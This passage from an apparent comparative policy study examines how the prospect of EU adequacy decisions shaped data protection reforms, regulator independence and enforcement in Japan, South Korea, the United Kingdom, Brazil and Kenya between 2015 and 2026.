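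Japan has not extended most of its rules for European data to other personal data. More than eight years after the PPC adopted them, Japanese law still has a shorter list of sensitive data for other cases, looser limits on the purposes for which data can be used, and a weaker definition of anonymised data.

### What the regulator has enforced

The Commission's first review, in April 2023, found that Japan still protected EU data adequately. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), it moved future reviews to a four-year cycle, which puts the next one in 2027. But the review also showed how rarely the PPC used its stronger powers. Between April 2019 and September 2020 it reported:

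| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for reports or documents | 459 |
| Cases in which it gave guidance | 210 |
| Disputes mediated | 45 |
| On-site inspections | 6 |
| Formal recommendations | 5 |
| Binding orders | 2 |
| Fines or prison sentences for disobeying an order | 0 |

None of this concerned the Supplementary Rules. The PPC had received no complaints about them and had opened no investigations of its own. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because European customers are unlikely to know what a Japanese company does with their data, and the website of the PPC's inquiry line described the service as "Japanese only". The Commission asked for random checks, clearer guidelines and a notice that help was available in English.

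Commission staff suggested that the PPC's approach might reflect a wider Japanese preference for mediation and guidance over binding decisions, citing earlier work by Greenleaf and the Japanese scholar Fumio Shimpo. Guidance can change what companies do. In 2021 the PPC found that Line, which runs Japan's most popular messaging app, had let a Chinese software company see users' data, including chat messages. The PPC found no specific violation of the Act, but Line changed its privacy policy to name the destination countries and improved its controls on transfers.

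Even so, Japanese experts regard weak enforcement as a problem. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview about the latest reform, the administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga said that the conditions for an order had been too strict. The PPC had issued hardly any orders, and in some twenty years regulators had only once used the emergency procedure, which allows an order without a prior recommendation.

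### The amendment of 2026

The Diet passed another amendment on 10 July 2026. The lower house had approved it in May with votes from the two governing parties and the Democratic Party for the People, and the Centrist Reform Alliance and Sanseito voted against it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* (2026).

The amendment strengthens enforcement. The PPC will be able to issue orders at an earlier stage and, for the first time, to impose a financial penalty directly. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) lists five conditions for a penalty:

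1. The company committed one of four kinds of violation, such as sharing data without the consent it needed.
2. It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
3. It did not take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
4. The harm to people's rights was significant.
5. The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

The penalty equals what the company received. If a company unlawfully sold 50,000 customer records for 10 million yen, it would have to pay about 10 million yen. A company that let hackers steal the same records would probably pay no penalty, because poor security is not one of the four violations. Under the GDPR, fines for the most serious violations can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Uga regretted that the government had left out a proposal for collective lawsuits.

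The amendment also protects children under 16, whose parents or guardians must generally consent for them, and lets people stop companies from using certain biometric data, such as facial features. These rules apply to everyone's data.

Other parts loosen the Act. Companies will be able to share personal data without consent for "statistical creation", which includes training AI models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti* (2026), citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, reports that the exception covers sensitive data and aims to make Japan more competitive in AI. Recipients may use the data only for the purpose they have published and may not pass it on. Under draft rules described in Rijo's *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (2026), a public web page would list each such deal and name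 both parties.

Japanese industry had more visible influence on this bill than the EU did. Sakamaki (2026) describes heavy lobbying and compromises during the drafting in *Japan data protection overhaul may test PPC's authority to regulate*. The lawyer Nakazaki notes in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* that the bill does not adopt the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground for every use of data.

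The amendment makes the Act easier to enforce but weakens people's control over whether companies share their data for statistics and AI. Most of it is not yet in force. Heavier criminal penalties begin on 17 January 2027, and the rest must take effect by 17 July 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). The Commission will probably want to know whether the AI exception applies to EU data, and the PPC could respond with another Supplementary Rule.

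Japan has meanwhile asked for more recognition. After the 2021 amendment put public bodies under the PPC, Japan and the EU began talks on extending the adequacy decision to universities and the public sector. They had finished the talks on academia and research by September 2025, according to a joint statement from the European Commission (2025), but the decision still covers only businesses.

### Verdict on Japan

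Japan's law changed a great deal between 2015 and 2026, and most of the changes strengthened it. The Supplementary Rules exist only because Japan wanted an adequacy decision. EU recognition was probably one of several reasons for the 2015 reform, and it helped shape two parts of the 2020 amendment. There is no good evidence that it was a reason for the 2021 merger of the privacy laws or the 2026 amendment.

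The Supplementary Rules sit at the lowest level because they protect only data from the EU. The 2015 and 2020 reforms reach the middle level because they protect everyone's data. Japan does not reach the highest level. Its regulator relies mostly on guidance, had not investigated any company under the Supplementary Rules by the time of the 2023 review, and does not yet have the power to impose penalties.

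## 2015 to 2026: South Korea and the move from special rules to general law

South Korea already had a strict privacy law when the Commission made it and Japan priorities for adequacy talks in January 2017. South Korea received its decision almost three years after Japan, mainly because its privacy regulator could not enforce the law.

### A regulator without powers

Korea's National Assembly passed the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) in 2011. The Act created a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), but left enforcement to the interior ministry. In 2015 the government set up a task force with the private sector to prepare for an EU assessment, according to the National Law Review.

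The EU expects a country to have an independent regulator that functions effectively, but no single Korean body met both requirements. Meyer, in *South Korea's EU adequacy decision rests on new legislative proposals*, quotes a Korean lawyer who explained that the ministry could enforce the Act but was not independent, while the PIPC was independent but could not enforce it.

Korea then sought a narrower decision based on its Network Act, which governed privacy online. The Korea Communications Commission enforced that law and met both requirements. The Act covered most big companies' online business in Korea, but the Korean authorities confirmed to the European Commission that it would cover only a limited range of transfers from Europe. A partial decision had worked for Canada because PIPEDA covered most businesses that received European data.

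In November 2018 the National Assembly received bills to move the privacy enforcement powers of both the ministry and the communications regulator to the PIPC. *Issues of Adequacy Decision of GDPR and Policy Responses* (Park and Yang, 2019) reports that Korea had by then failed twice to qualify for an adequacy decision, and recommends making the PIPC independent in substance.

### The 2020 amendments

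The Assembly passed the bills on 9 January 2020 as part of a package Koreans call the "Data 3 Acts", and they took effect that August. The PIPC became a central government agency with its own powers to investigate companies, issue orders and impose fines. The European Commission (2021) called the reform "a major step in the adequacy talks", which the two sides concluded in 2021.

EU recognition was a stated aim of the PIPA amendment. The Korean lawyer 김 lists three purposes in *데이터3법 현황과 주요이슈*: to develop data-based industries and create jobs, to spare companies and the public the confusion of having several supervisors, and to secure the regulator's independence as an essential condition for EU adequacy.

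The industrial purpose received more public attention. Oh's *'Data 3 Acts' Passed by National Assembly... Boosting Personal Information Utilization* introduced the package as a way to revitalise the big data industry. Companies could now use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. People lost their rights to see, correct or delete data used in this way.

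Jeong's *Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse in the Data 3 Act* reports that the chair of Korea's National Human Rights Commission complained that legislators had not discussed human rights protection enough. Businesses also influenced the detailed rules. *지능정보사회 대비 데이터 법제도 개선 방향*, a report by the Korean research institute ETRI, records that the government adopted industry's position on when companies could reuse data and relaxed draft limits on combining datasets.

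Korea would probably have merged its privacy supervisors eventually without the EU, because their overlapping roles annoyed companies and legislators. But it could have given all the powers to a ministry. The EU's objection is the best explanation for why an independent body received them.

### The decision of December 2021 and its six rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.12.2021* (2021) covers public bodies as well as companies, so it is broader than the decision on Japan. It excludes missionary work by religious organisations, the selection of candidates by political parties, and credit data held by banks, insurers and other firms under Korea's financial regulator. The Commission suggested that it could add those firms if the PIPC took over their supervision.

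Like Japan, Korea adopted Supplementary Rules to close the remaining gaps. The PIPC issued them as a notification, a type of regulation that Korean courts enforce. In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court ordered a company to pay people compensation because it had violated a notification on data security.

The table summarises the six rules in the PIPC's *Supplementary rules* (2021) and what the Commission's 2026 review says will happen to them.

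| Subject | What the rule requires | Data covered, as the rule is worded | After the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The Korean recipient must keep to the purpose for which the foreign sender transferred the data, with listed exceptions | Data from any foreign country | Stays |
| 2. Onward transfer | A company sending data abroad without consent must secure Korean-level protection in a binding document | All | To be revoked |
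| 3. Notice | The recipient must tell people within a month what data it received, why, and how long it will keep them | EU data only | Stays |
| 4. Pseudonymised data | The exemptions apply only to statistics, research and archiving, and the company must anonymise any data it has not destroyed afterwards | All, with EU data as an example | To be revoked |
| 5. Corrective measures, first part | Any breach of the Act's principles, rights or duties is enough for the PIPC to issue an order | All | To be revoked |
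| 5. Corrective measures, second part | Government bodies must follow a PIPC recommendation unless they can show that they did not break the law | All | Stays |
| 6. National security | The Act's general principles and rights still apply to intelligence data | All | Stays |

The difference in treatment is clearest in the notice rule. If a Seoul games company receives a French player's record from its French subsidiary, it must inform the player without waiting for a request. If it buys a Korean player's record from another Korean company, it generally has to inform the player only on request, unless it is large enough to have a separate duty to notify. The company may not have to inform the French player either if it has no contact details and finding them would take excessive effort.

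### Assurances on police and intelligence access

Most of PIPA's duties do not apply to personal data that agencies collect for national security. The Commission therefore relied on the rule that keeps the general principles in force, and on written assurances from the Korean government. Officials said that police and intelligence agencies use personal data only as far as strictly necessary, and that people have effective legal protection. They also said that the constitutional right to privacy covers foreigners, although the Commission acknowledged that no Korean court had yet ruled on a foreigner's privacy.

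The EDPB agreed that Korea's supervisory system was independent and effective, but asked the Commission to clarify what a European would have to prove in a complaint to the PIPC or a Korean court, according to EFDPO's *EDPB adopts opinion on draft South Korea Adequacy Decision*.

Korea has since added notification requirements, oversight and procedural safeguards to its laws on communications and telecoms data. The telecoms change followed a July 2022 ruling by Korea's Constitutional Court, which objected that people never learned when agencies had obtained their subscriber details. The court would have considered that question even without an adequacy decision.

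### The first review and the rules that became general law

The EU and South Korea held their review meeting in October 2025, with four EDPB representatives in the EU delegation. In its *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2026), published on 23 July, the European Commission found that Korea still protected EU data adequately and that the two legal systems had become more alike.

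Korea had amended PIPA twice since the decision. The March 2023 amendment made most of the changes. It gave people the right to withdraw consent, move their data to another service and challenge automated decisions. The April 2025 amendment was much narrower and dealt mainly with the local representatives of foreign companies.

The Commission reported that PIPA now contains the substance of two Supplementary Rules and part of another, so the PIPC will revoke them:

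- **Onward transfer:** The old Act let companies send data abroad without consent in some cases, for example for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. The Supplementary Rule made them guarantee protection in a contract or similar document. The amended Act instead sets out the permitted grounds for transfers, such as consent, certification by the PIPC or the PIPC's recognition of the destination country, and lets the PIPC stop a transfer.
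- **Pseudonymised data:** The 2020 amendments had exempted such data from the duty to destroy data that a company no longer needs. The Supplementary Rule compensated by requiring anonymisation. The Act now requires destruction, and it also clarifies which of people's rights the exemption removes.
- **Orders to companies:** Under the old Act, the PIPC could issue an order only if inaction was likely to cause damage that would be difficult to remedy. The Supplementary Rule interpreted this condition so broadly that almost any violation met it, and the Act now makes that interpretation unnecessary.

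The Commission emphasises that South Korea's protections now apply to all personal data "irrespective of their origin". This is better evidence of a general rise in standards than anything in Japan, where the Diet made only one of the original Supplementary Rules redundant.

However, the wording of the 2021 rules makes the rise in standards look smaller. The PIPC had written all three provisions as interpretations of PIPA that applied to everyone, with EU data at most as an example. The only rule it expressly limited to EU data, the one on notice, is still in force but is not part of the general law. Putting the three provisions into the Act probably did more to secure protections that Koreans already had on paper than to give them new ones. Those protections are now harder to remove, because the PIPC can rewrite a notification by itself, but only the Assembly can amend the Act.

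The rule on pseudonymised data also fixed a weakness that the Assembly had created in 2020. Koreans now have more protection than in 2021, but companies can still use pseudonymised data in ways the law did not allow before the Data 3 Acts.

### Was the EU the reason for the 2023 amendment?

The subjects of the 2023 amendment suggest that the EU's concerns influenced it. According to JD Supra, the EDPB was concerned in 2021 about the exemptions for pseudonymised data, the limited grounds for withdrawing consent and the rules on onward transfers. The Assembly changed all three in 2023.

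But the PIPC had published its draft bill on 6 January 2021, months before the EDPB gave its opinion. Shin & Kim's *個人情報保護委員会、「個人情報保護法」２次一部改正法律（案）立法予告* (2021) describes the bill as an attempt to finish what the 2020 package had left out. The bill was meant to bring transfer rules into line with international standards such as the GDPR, but most of its aims had nothing to do with EU recognition. It was also meant to end separate rules for online and offline businesses, regulate cameras on drones and self-driving cars, and replace criminal penalties with larger fines.

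Korea also had its adequacy decision by the time the Assembly voted, and EU data already had the extra protection. The approaching review gave Korea a reason not to weaken the law, but did not require it to extend any of that protection to Koreans.

The EU was therefore more of a model than a source of pressure in 2023. Its earlier pressure may still have mattered indirectly, because the strengthened regulator that Korea had created partly to satisfy the Commission drafted the bill. A ministry responsible for promoting industry might have written a weaker bill, but this can't be tested.

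### Fines for companies in Korea

Korea has enforced its privacy law much more heavily than the other countries discussed so far. These are some of the PIPC's largest fines:

| Company | Date | Fine (billion won) | Main violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | September 2022 | 69.2 | Collecting data on users' online activity for advertising without valid consent |
| Meta | September 2022 | 30.8 | The same |
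| SK Telecom | August 2025 | 134.8 | Data breach |
| Coupang | June 2026 | 624.7 | Data breach and collecting data without consent |
| KT | July 2026 | 54.0 | Data breach |

A Seoul court upheld the Google and Meta fines in January 2025. The fine on Coupang, an online retailer, far exceeded the previous record, which was imposed on the telecoms company SK Telecom (Digital Today, 2026). The PIPC fined Coupang 423.6 billion won for a breach that exposed the data of more than 33 million customers, and 201.1 billion won for collecting data without consent (Fortune, 2026).

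Reuters calculated that the total was worth about US$409 million, or 1.4 per cent of Coupang's 2025 revenue (*South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty*, 2026). Coupang has promised to challenge the fine, and The Korea Times expected a backlash in the United States, where the company's shares trade (*Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*, 2026).

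The PIPC also accused KT of obstructing its investigation, and it referred another telecoms company, LG Uplus, to criminal investigators for tampering with evidence (PIPC (2026)).

The 2023 amendment allowed fines of this size by raising the maximum to 3 per cent of a company's total sales, excluding sales unrelated to the violation. Asia Economy's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* reports that the government wanted to match global levels and to move punishment from individual employees to companies. The GDPR's fines were an obvious comparison.

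Korea then raised its maximum fine above the GDPR's 4 per cent of revenue. Since 11 September 2026, a company that leaks the data of more than 10 million people through gross negligence, or repeatedly breaks the law, can be fined up to 10 per cent of its revenue. The Financial News (2026) attributes the change to public anxiety after a series of breaches. The amendment also makes chief executives ultimately responsible for data protection. The EU did not ask for these changes, and an EU demand could hardly explain a maximum fine more than twice the EU's own.

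### Random checks and the EDPB's statement

The large fines concerned companies' treatment of people in Korea, so they are weak evidence of whether companies follow the remaining Supplementary Rules. The Commission's report names no case in which the PIPC enforced those rules, and its first recommendation was that the PIPC carry out random checks to detect violations. The Commission had asked Japan to do the same three years earlier.

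Complaints from Europeans are as unlikely to reveal violations in Korea as in Japan, but checks are less urgent because Korean companies know that their regulator investigates and fines. The request does not bind the PIPC. In the same report, the Commission proposed reviewing Korea every four years instead of every three, which would put the next review in about 2030.

The Commission also asked the PIPC to make clear that companies cannot rely on Cross Border Privacy Rules certificates to send data abroad. PIPA does not recognise these certificates, so the request concerned guidance rather than a gap in the law.

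The EDPB adopted its *Statement 2/2026* (2026) on the review in November. When announcing it, the EDPB welcomed the right to withdraw consent, the right to refuse or question automated decisions, the clearer transfer rules and the PIPC's stronger powers. It also agreed to reviews every four years. Its chair, Anu Talus, said that the amendments had "facilitated the processing of data by controllers" while keeping protection essentially equivalent to the GDPR's. The endorsement carries some weight because the EDPB had criticised the draft decision in 2021 and its members do not make trade policy.

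The announcement does not mention a law that the Assembly had passed on 20 August, four weeks after the Commission finished its review. The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) explains that companies will be able to go beyond PIPA's existing legal grounds when using lawfully collected data to develop AI, if pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be good enough or the development serves the public interest. The PIPC will have to approve and supervise these uses, and companies must disclose them. The law takes effect six months after promulgation.

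This loosens the limits on reusing Koreans' data. For EU data, the Supplementary Rule on purpose limitation still binds Korean recipients, but it allows exceptions listed in PIPA. The PIPC has not yet written the detailed rules on AI. Like Japan, Korea could keep its recognition by exempting EU data from the change.

### Korea's recognition of the EU

The 2023 amendment also let the PIPC recognise countries whose data protection is substantially equivalent to Korea's, a power modelled on the EU's adequacy decisions. Companies had generally needed a person's consent to give their data to a third party abroad. They can now send data to a recognised country without separate consent to the transfer.

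The EU was the first to receive this recognition, on 16 September 2025, which made the arrangement mutual. The recognition coves all 30 countries of the European Economic Area but excludes credit data and resident registration numbers, Korea's national ID numbers. According to BKL's *Recognition of the Equivalence of the EU Personal Data Protection Framework* (2025), the PIPC will start reviewing it three months before 15 September 2028, and Koreans who have trouble pursuing a complaint with a European regulator can ask the PIPC for help.

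The PIPC began assessing the United Kingdom in October 2026 (방, 2026, *개보위, 영국과 개인정보 보호 동등성 인정 검토 착수*). At a forum the PIPC held in September, a lawyer and a representative of Korea's privacy officers urged it to adopt standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules as well (방, 2026, *개인정보 국외 이전...SCC·BCR 도입해야*). Korea has thus copied one of the EU's transfer tools and may copy others, but these tools mainly make it easier to export Koreans' data.

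### Verdict on South Korea

Korea's law changed substantially between 2020 and 2026. It gained an independent regulator with real powers, new individual rights and much larger fines. It also gave companies more freedom to use pseudonymised data and will soon give them more freedom to develop AI.

EU recognition was one of the main reasons Korea made its regulator independent. Korea did so after two failed attempts to gain recognition, and it named adequacy as an aim. The Supplementary Rules would not exist without the adequacy decision. The GDPR was an important model for the 2023 amendment, and recognition was probably one of several reasons for it. The 2026 penalties were a response to data breaches in Korea and the public's reaction to them.

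Korea is the first country in this record to reach the highest level, because its law protects everyone's data and the regulator enforces it with fines large enough for companies to notice. The EU deserves some of the credit for the regulator, but much less for how often and how severely the regulator has used its powers. The notice rule remains at the lowest level, and nobody has yet shown that companies follow it.

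## 2018 to 2026: the United Kingdom, Brazil and Kenya

South Korea had to strengthen its law to win recognition, but the United Kingdom started with the EU's own law. That makes the United Kingdom the best test of whether an adequacy decision stops a government from weakening privacy protection. Brazil passed a law modelled on the GDPR in 2018 and Kenya did so in 2019, when many other countries were doing the same, and both held adequacy talks only later. Their cases help show whether the hope of recognition led governments to copy EU law.

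### Britain's recognition and its expiry date

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it became a third country but kept the GDPR almost unchanged in domestic law as the UK GDPR. Some experts thought British surveillance law might prevent recognition, according to Lynskey and colleagues, but the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions on 28 June 2021, a general one and one for police data. Because British ministers were already talking about changing the law, the Commission set both to expire after four years, the first time it had put an expiry date on an adequacy decision.

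The general decision left out data used for immigration control. British law let the Home Office refuse people access to their own files if disclosure was likely to prejudice immigration control. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, challenged this exemption, and the Court of Appeal ruled against the government in May 2021. Ministers added safeguards in 2022 and, after losing a second case, added more in 2024. Officials must now consider each case separately and restrict people's rights only as far as is proportionate.

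The Commission then extended its decision to immigration data, as the legal scholar Karen Mc Cullagh explains in *EU–UK Data Adequacy Decisions Renewed*. The change to the immigration exemption improved British law, but the courts deserve most of the credit. The government had lost twice in court and would have had to change the exemption even if the Commission had ignored it.

### Which proposals survived

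In September 2021 the Conservative government began consulting on changes to the UK GDPR. Its proposals included abolishing the rule on decisions made entirely by computer and charging people a fee to see their own data. The government dropped both in June 2022, after most respondents had opposed the first.

The UK's Conservative government introduced a data protection bill in July 2022 and replaced it with a second version in March 2023, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government introduced its own bill in October 2024, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. Labour kept many of the Conservative proposals but left out several that would have reduced companies' duties or people's rights.

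| Proposal in the Conservative bills | In the 2025 Act? |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of personal data | No |
| Replace independent data protection officers with a senior manager | No |
| Require fewer businesses to keep records of how they use data | No |
| Let companies refuse "vexatious" requests from people who want to see their data | No |
| Let ministers set strategic priorities for the regulator | No |
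| Let organisations use data for listed public interests without weighing people's rights | Yes, but without political campaigning on the list |
| Treat listed new uses of data as compatible with the original purpose | Yes |
| Allow more decisions made entirely by computer | Yes |

Adequacy influenced the government's general approach. The House of Lords European Affairs Committee held an inquiry into the risk of losing adequacy and wrote to the Secretary of State in October 2024. According to Mc Cullagh, who gave evidence to the inquiry, the committee warned of extra costs for businesses and public services and said that renewal should be the government's "immediate data protection policy priority". The Secretary of State agreed that keeping adequacy was a priority and described the talks already under way with the Commission.

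Adequacy probably made ministers more cautious, but the evidence does not show that it led them to drop any particular proposal. The committee wrote in the month the bill appeared, too late to have much effect on the draft. Labour had also criticised the Conservative bills while in opposition, and some of the dropped proposals offered little to firms that must follow the GDPR for their European customers anyway.

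### Recognised legitimate interests

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. The 2025 Act removes this balancing test for a list of "recognised legitimate interests". These include giving data to a public authority that needs it, protecting national security, detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people.

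A smart doorbell maker that relied on its legitimate interests under the GDPR to give the police footage of a street would have to consider the privacy of passers-by. Under the British rule, it would only have to show that using the footage is necessary to detect crime.

Ministers can also add to the list. This did not worry the Commission, because a new entry must serve one of the public objectives in Article 23 of the UK GDPR. The Commission concluded that companies could not rely on the list for commercial purposes.

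Mariano delli Santi disputed this for Open Rights Group in *Analysis of the Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (2025). He pointed out that the objectives in Article 23 include "an important economic or financial interest" of the country, and that a minister only has to "consider" that an addition serves one of them. He also argued that a data broker could already sell records to the police by claiming to help detect crime.

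The broker example is probably overstated, since the broker would still have to show that the sale was necessary. His point about future additions is stronger, because Parliament must approve them but can't amend them, and a court would find it hard to overrule a minister's opinion about the national economic interest.

### Compatible purposes

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from reusing data in ways incompatible with the reason they collected it. The 2025 Act lists new uses that always count as compatible, including protecting public security and catching offenders.

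Lynskey and colleagues object that such uses may have nothing to do with the original purpose. They are most concerned that the two lists together could let a private company collect data without weighing people's rights and then reuse it for a loosely worded public interest. They find this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's case law on proportionality.

The GDPR also allows incompatible reuse for aims such as public security, but only under an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate. The British government can argue that its list is such a law, but the list covers every company and every kind of data, so nobody has to ask whether a particular reuse is proportionate.

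### Automated decisions

The GDPR generally bars companies from making important decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, entirely by computer. The main exceptions are explicit consent, a contract that requires such a decision, and a specific law. The 2025 Act keeps a similar restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data. When a decision uses no sensitive data, a British lender can now let software reject applicants without their consent. The lender must tell them about the decision, let them contest it and have a person review it if they ask.

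The burden has therefore moved from the company to the applicant, who has to object before a human looks at the case. This change is still much milder than the 2021 proposal, which would have removed the rule and left no specific right to human review. The Commission also could not easily demand more, because it had recognised Japan's protection as adequate in 2019 even though Japan had no general rule on automated decisions.

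### Objections to the renewal

The Commission extended the 2021 decisions to December 2025 because it needed time to assess the new Act. It published drafts of the new decisions on 22 July. Delli Santi's reply two months later covered much more than the clauses above, and he also objected to some changes that predate the Act.

In 2023, British regulations removed the references to a separate right to data protection from the UK GDPR. "Fundamental rights" in that law now means rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The Commission answered that the Convention covers personal data as part of private life. Delli Santi replied that the EU's right applies to any use of personal data, whereas people relying on the Convention must show that the use interferes with their private life. He also quoted the Cambridge legal scholar David Erdos, who expects other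 interests to outweigh people's rights more easily now.

Another objection concerns sensitive data. Ministers can now add categories and set the conditions on which companies may use them. The Commission saw no risk, because ministers can't remove or alter the existing categories. Delli Santi thinks ministers could avoid this limit by declaring party membership a new category and then exempting it, although it is already protected as a political opinion. A court could well treat this as altering an existing category, so the risk depends on an untested reading of the Act.

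Lynskey and colleagues raised a more serious problem with surveillance. A 2024 law lets British intelligence agencies use bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, on the authority of an agency head or someone acting on their behalf. In urgent cases and for some categories of data, no judge has to approve the use first. The scholars consider this incompatible with the Court of Justice's requirement of independent prior approval. The UK passed this law when its adequacy decision had only about a year left, which suggests that the expiry date restrained ministers less on intelligence than on commercial data.

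In its opinion of 16 October 2025, the EDPB asked the Commission to monitor changes to how the regulator is run, ministers' new powers and the rules on automated decisions. The Commission adopted both renewals that December, and they last until the end of 2031. Wahl (2026), in *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, notes that monitoring is particularly important because ministers can change the framework further through secondary legislation.

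The renewal may have weakened the restraint. Before December 2025, British ministers did not know how much they could change without losing recognition. They now know that the Commission will accept everything in the 2025 Act, so a later government could treat it as a starting point for further changes. The powers to add legitimate interests and new categories of data make this easier, because ministers can use them without passing another Act.

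Even so, people in Britain benefited from whatever restraint there was, because the government never tried to loosen the rules for British residents while keeping stricter ones for EU data, as Japan did with pseudonymised data.

### Brazil: a law with mostly domestic origins

Brazil passed its General Data Protection Law (LGPD in Portuguese) in August 2018. The justice ministry had first consulted the public on a draft in 2010, and the government sent Congress a bill in 2016. Privacy campaigners, academics and eventually many businesses supported a general law to replace scattered rules on consumers, credit and the internet. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected Brazilian Facebook users, made the subject urgent just as the GDPR took effect.

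The GDPR strongly influenced the text of Brazil's law, which gives people similar rights, requires a legal ground for every use of data and restricts transfers abroad. It also lets Brazil's regulator recognise other countries as adequate. The prospect of EU recognition may have helped, since the Commission had offered in 2017 to talk to countries in the Mercosur trade bloc that modernised their laws. But Brazilians had been working on the draft for seven years by then. The government was also trying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with its own privacy guidelines.

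The EU might have had more influence on the independence of Brazil's data protection regulator. President Temer vetoed the clause creating the regulator, arguing that Congress had no power to create such a body on its own initiative. He then set one up inside the presidency in December 2018. Brazil made it a separate public body with its own administration in 2022 and a full regulatory agency in September 2025.

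Making Brazil's data protection regulator independent in 2022 removed an obvious obstacle to an adequacy decision, but EU recognition was probably one reason among several for the change. The 2019 law that confirmed the regulator had already called its place in the presidency temporary and required a review within two years. The Supreme Court recognised data protection as a constitutional right in 2020, and Congress wrote that right into the constitution in February 2022. The government upgraded the regulator in 2025 to enforce a new law protecting children online, twelve days after the Commission had sent its draft adequacy decision to the EDPB.

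Kanstinger reports that the EDPB found Brazil's framework closely aligned with the GDPR, and the EU and Brazil adopted mutual adequacy decisions in January 2026. The EU's decision covers transfers for business, administration and research, but not those made only for public security or law enforcement. The EU and Mercosur signed a trade agreement nine days before the first of the two decisions, so Brazil's government had a wider commercial reason to finish the talks.

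Brazil's regulator has used its powers against some large companies. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, then let the company resume in August after it agreed to tell users more and make it easier to refuse. In January 2025 it stopped Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Worldcoin project, from paying people to have their irises scanned. Its fines have been much weaker. The first, in 2023, was 14,400 reais (about US$3,000), while the law allows up to 50 million reais per violation.

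### Kenya: a European model and a hope of investment

Kenya's constitution has protected privacy since 2010, but Parliament did not pass the Data Protection Act until November 2019. The minister for information technology, Joe Mucheru, said the law complied with the GDPR, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Fortune Media, *Kenya passes data protection law crucial for tech investments*. The government wanted more investment in technology. Amazon's cloud business announced on the same day that it would build infrastructure in Kenya, and said the law had encouraged it.

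Kenya also faced a dispute at home over Huduma Namba, a digital identity number for which the government had begun registering citizens. Opponents went to court because Kenya had no law to protect the records. *Kenya has promulgated a Data Protection Act*, a page on a Kenyan government website, acknowledges that concern over the scheme sped up the law. The dispute explains the law's timing better than adequacy does, since the adequacy talks began more than four years later. The reference to European standards was aimed at investors as much as at Brussels.

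The copied rules still affected Kenyans. World Privacy Forum's *Expert Commentary* noted that the Act restricts automated decisions and that many Kenyan phone companies and start-ups used algorithms to approve small loans. A person would now have to take part in the final decision, with some exceptions, such as consent. Britain relaxed the same rule six years after Kenya adopted it.

The EU and Kenya launched their adequacy dialogue in Nairobi in May 2024. In remarks published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the EU's deputy ambassador said data would flow between Paris and Nairobi as freely as between Paris and Berlin.

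Kenya's data protection commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, has mostly described the benefits in commercial terms, especially for business process outsourcing, in which foreign companies hire Kenyan firms to run call centres or handle records. Her office, the ODPC, published *Data Without Borders* (2026), which the German government funded and the EU co-financed. It suggests that Kenya could gain US$208 million to US$395 million in trade a year, and up to US$6.2 billion in GDP.

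The trade figure is plausible, but the GDP figure is about sixteen times as large and is probably a poor guide to the effect of adequacy. It covers better data rules and data flows of every kind, and the researchers based it partly on results from Argentina. An interview about one large outsourcing firm gave a more concrete estimate. The firm already had about 500 positions serving the American market and might add another 500 for Europe.

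### What the EU asked Kenya to change

In late 2024, Kassait outlined the talks in PL&B's *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*. The two sides were looking for gaps in Kenya's rules, and she expected few because the Act largely mirrored the GDPR. She stressed the need for an independent regulator and hoped for a decision by mid-2025. The technical talks did not end until 16 November 2026. The delay may mean that the gaps were harder to close than she had expected, but neither side has explained it.

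The two governments have not announced which changes the EU requested. The best clue is a draft amendment bill that Gichana (2025) describes in *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019*. It would:

- reduce ministers' influence over the regulator's appointments, regulations and exemptions
- remove provisions for the regulator to collaborate with security agencies
- create a tribunal to hear appeals against the regulator's decisions
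- turn the right to move data between services, and protection from automated decisions, into explicit rights.

All of these would bring Kenya closer to the EU's requirements, and Kassait stressed independence in particular. But Gichana links the bill to the Worldcoin case and does not mention adequacy. Worldcoin had offered Kenyans money for scans of their eyes, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the data because it had not properly assessed the risks. The bill could therefore be a response to the scandal, to the EU or to both.

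The regulator's independence remains the weakest point. When the Kenyan policy network KICTANet released a brief on the regulator, its representative Victor Kapiyo praised the regulator's work but warned of limited funding, too few staff and political interference, Financial Fortune Media reported. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, a comparative legal study, finds that enforcement in Africa remains inconsistent for similar reasons.

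President Ruto has nominated Lydia Chelagat to succeed Kassait, subject to Parliament's approval, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Nominates New Data Privacy Chief* (2026).

The European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* confirmed on 24 November that both sides still have to go through their formal procedures. The EDPB will then give its opinion on a draft, which should make the EU's remaining concerns public. If the Commission adopts the decision, Kenya will be the first African country with an EU adequacy decision.

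### Verdicts on the three countries

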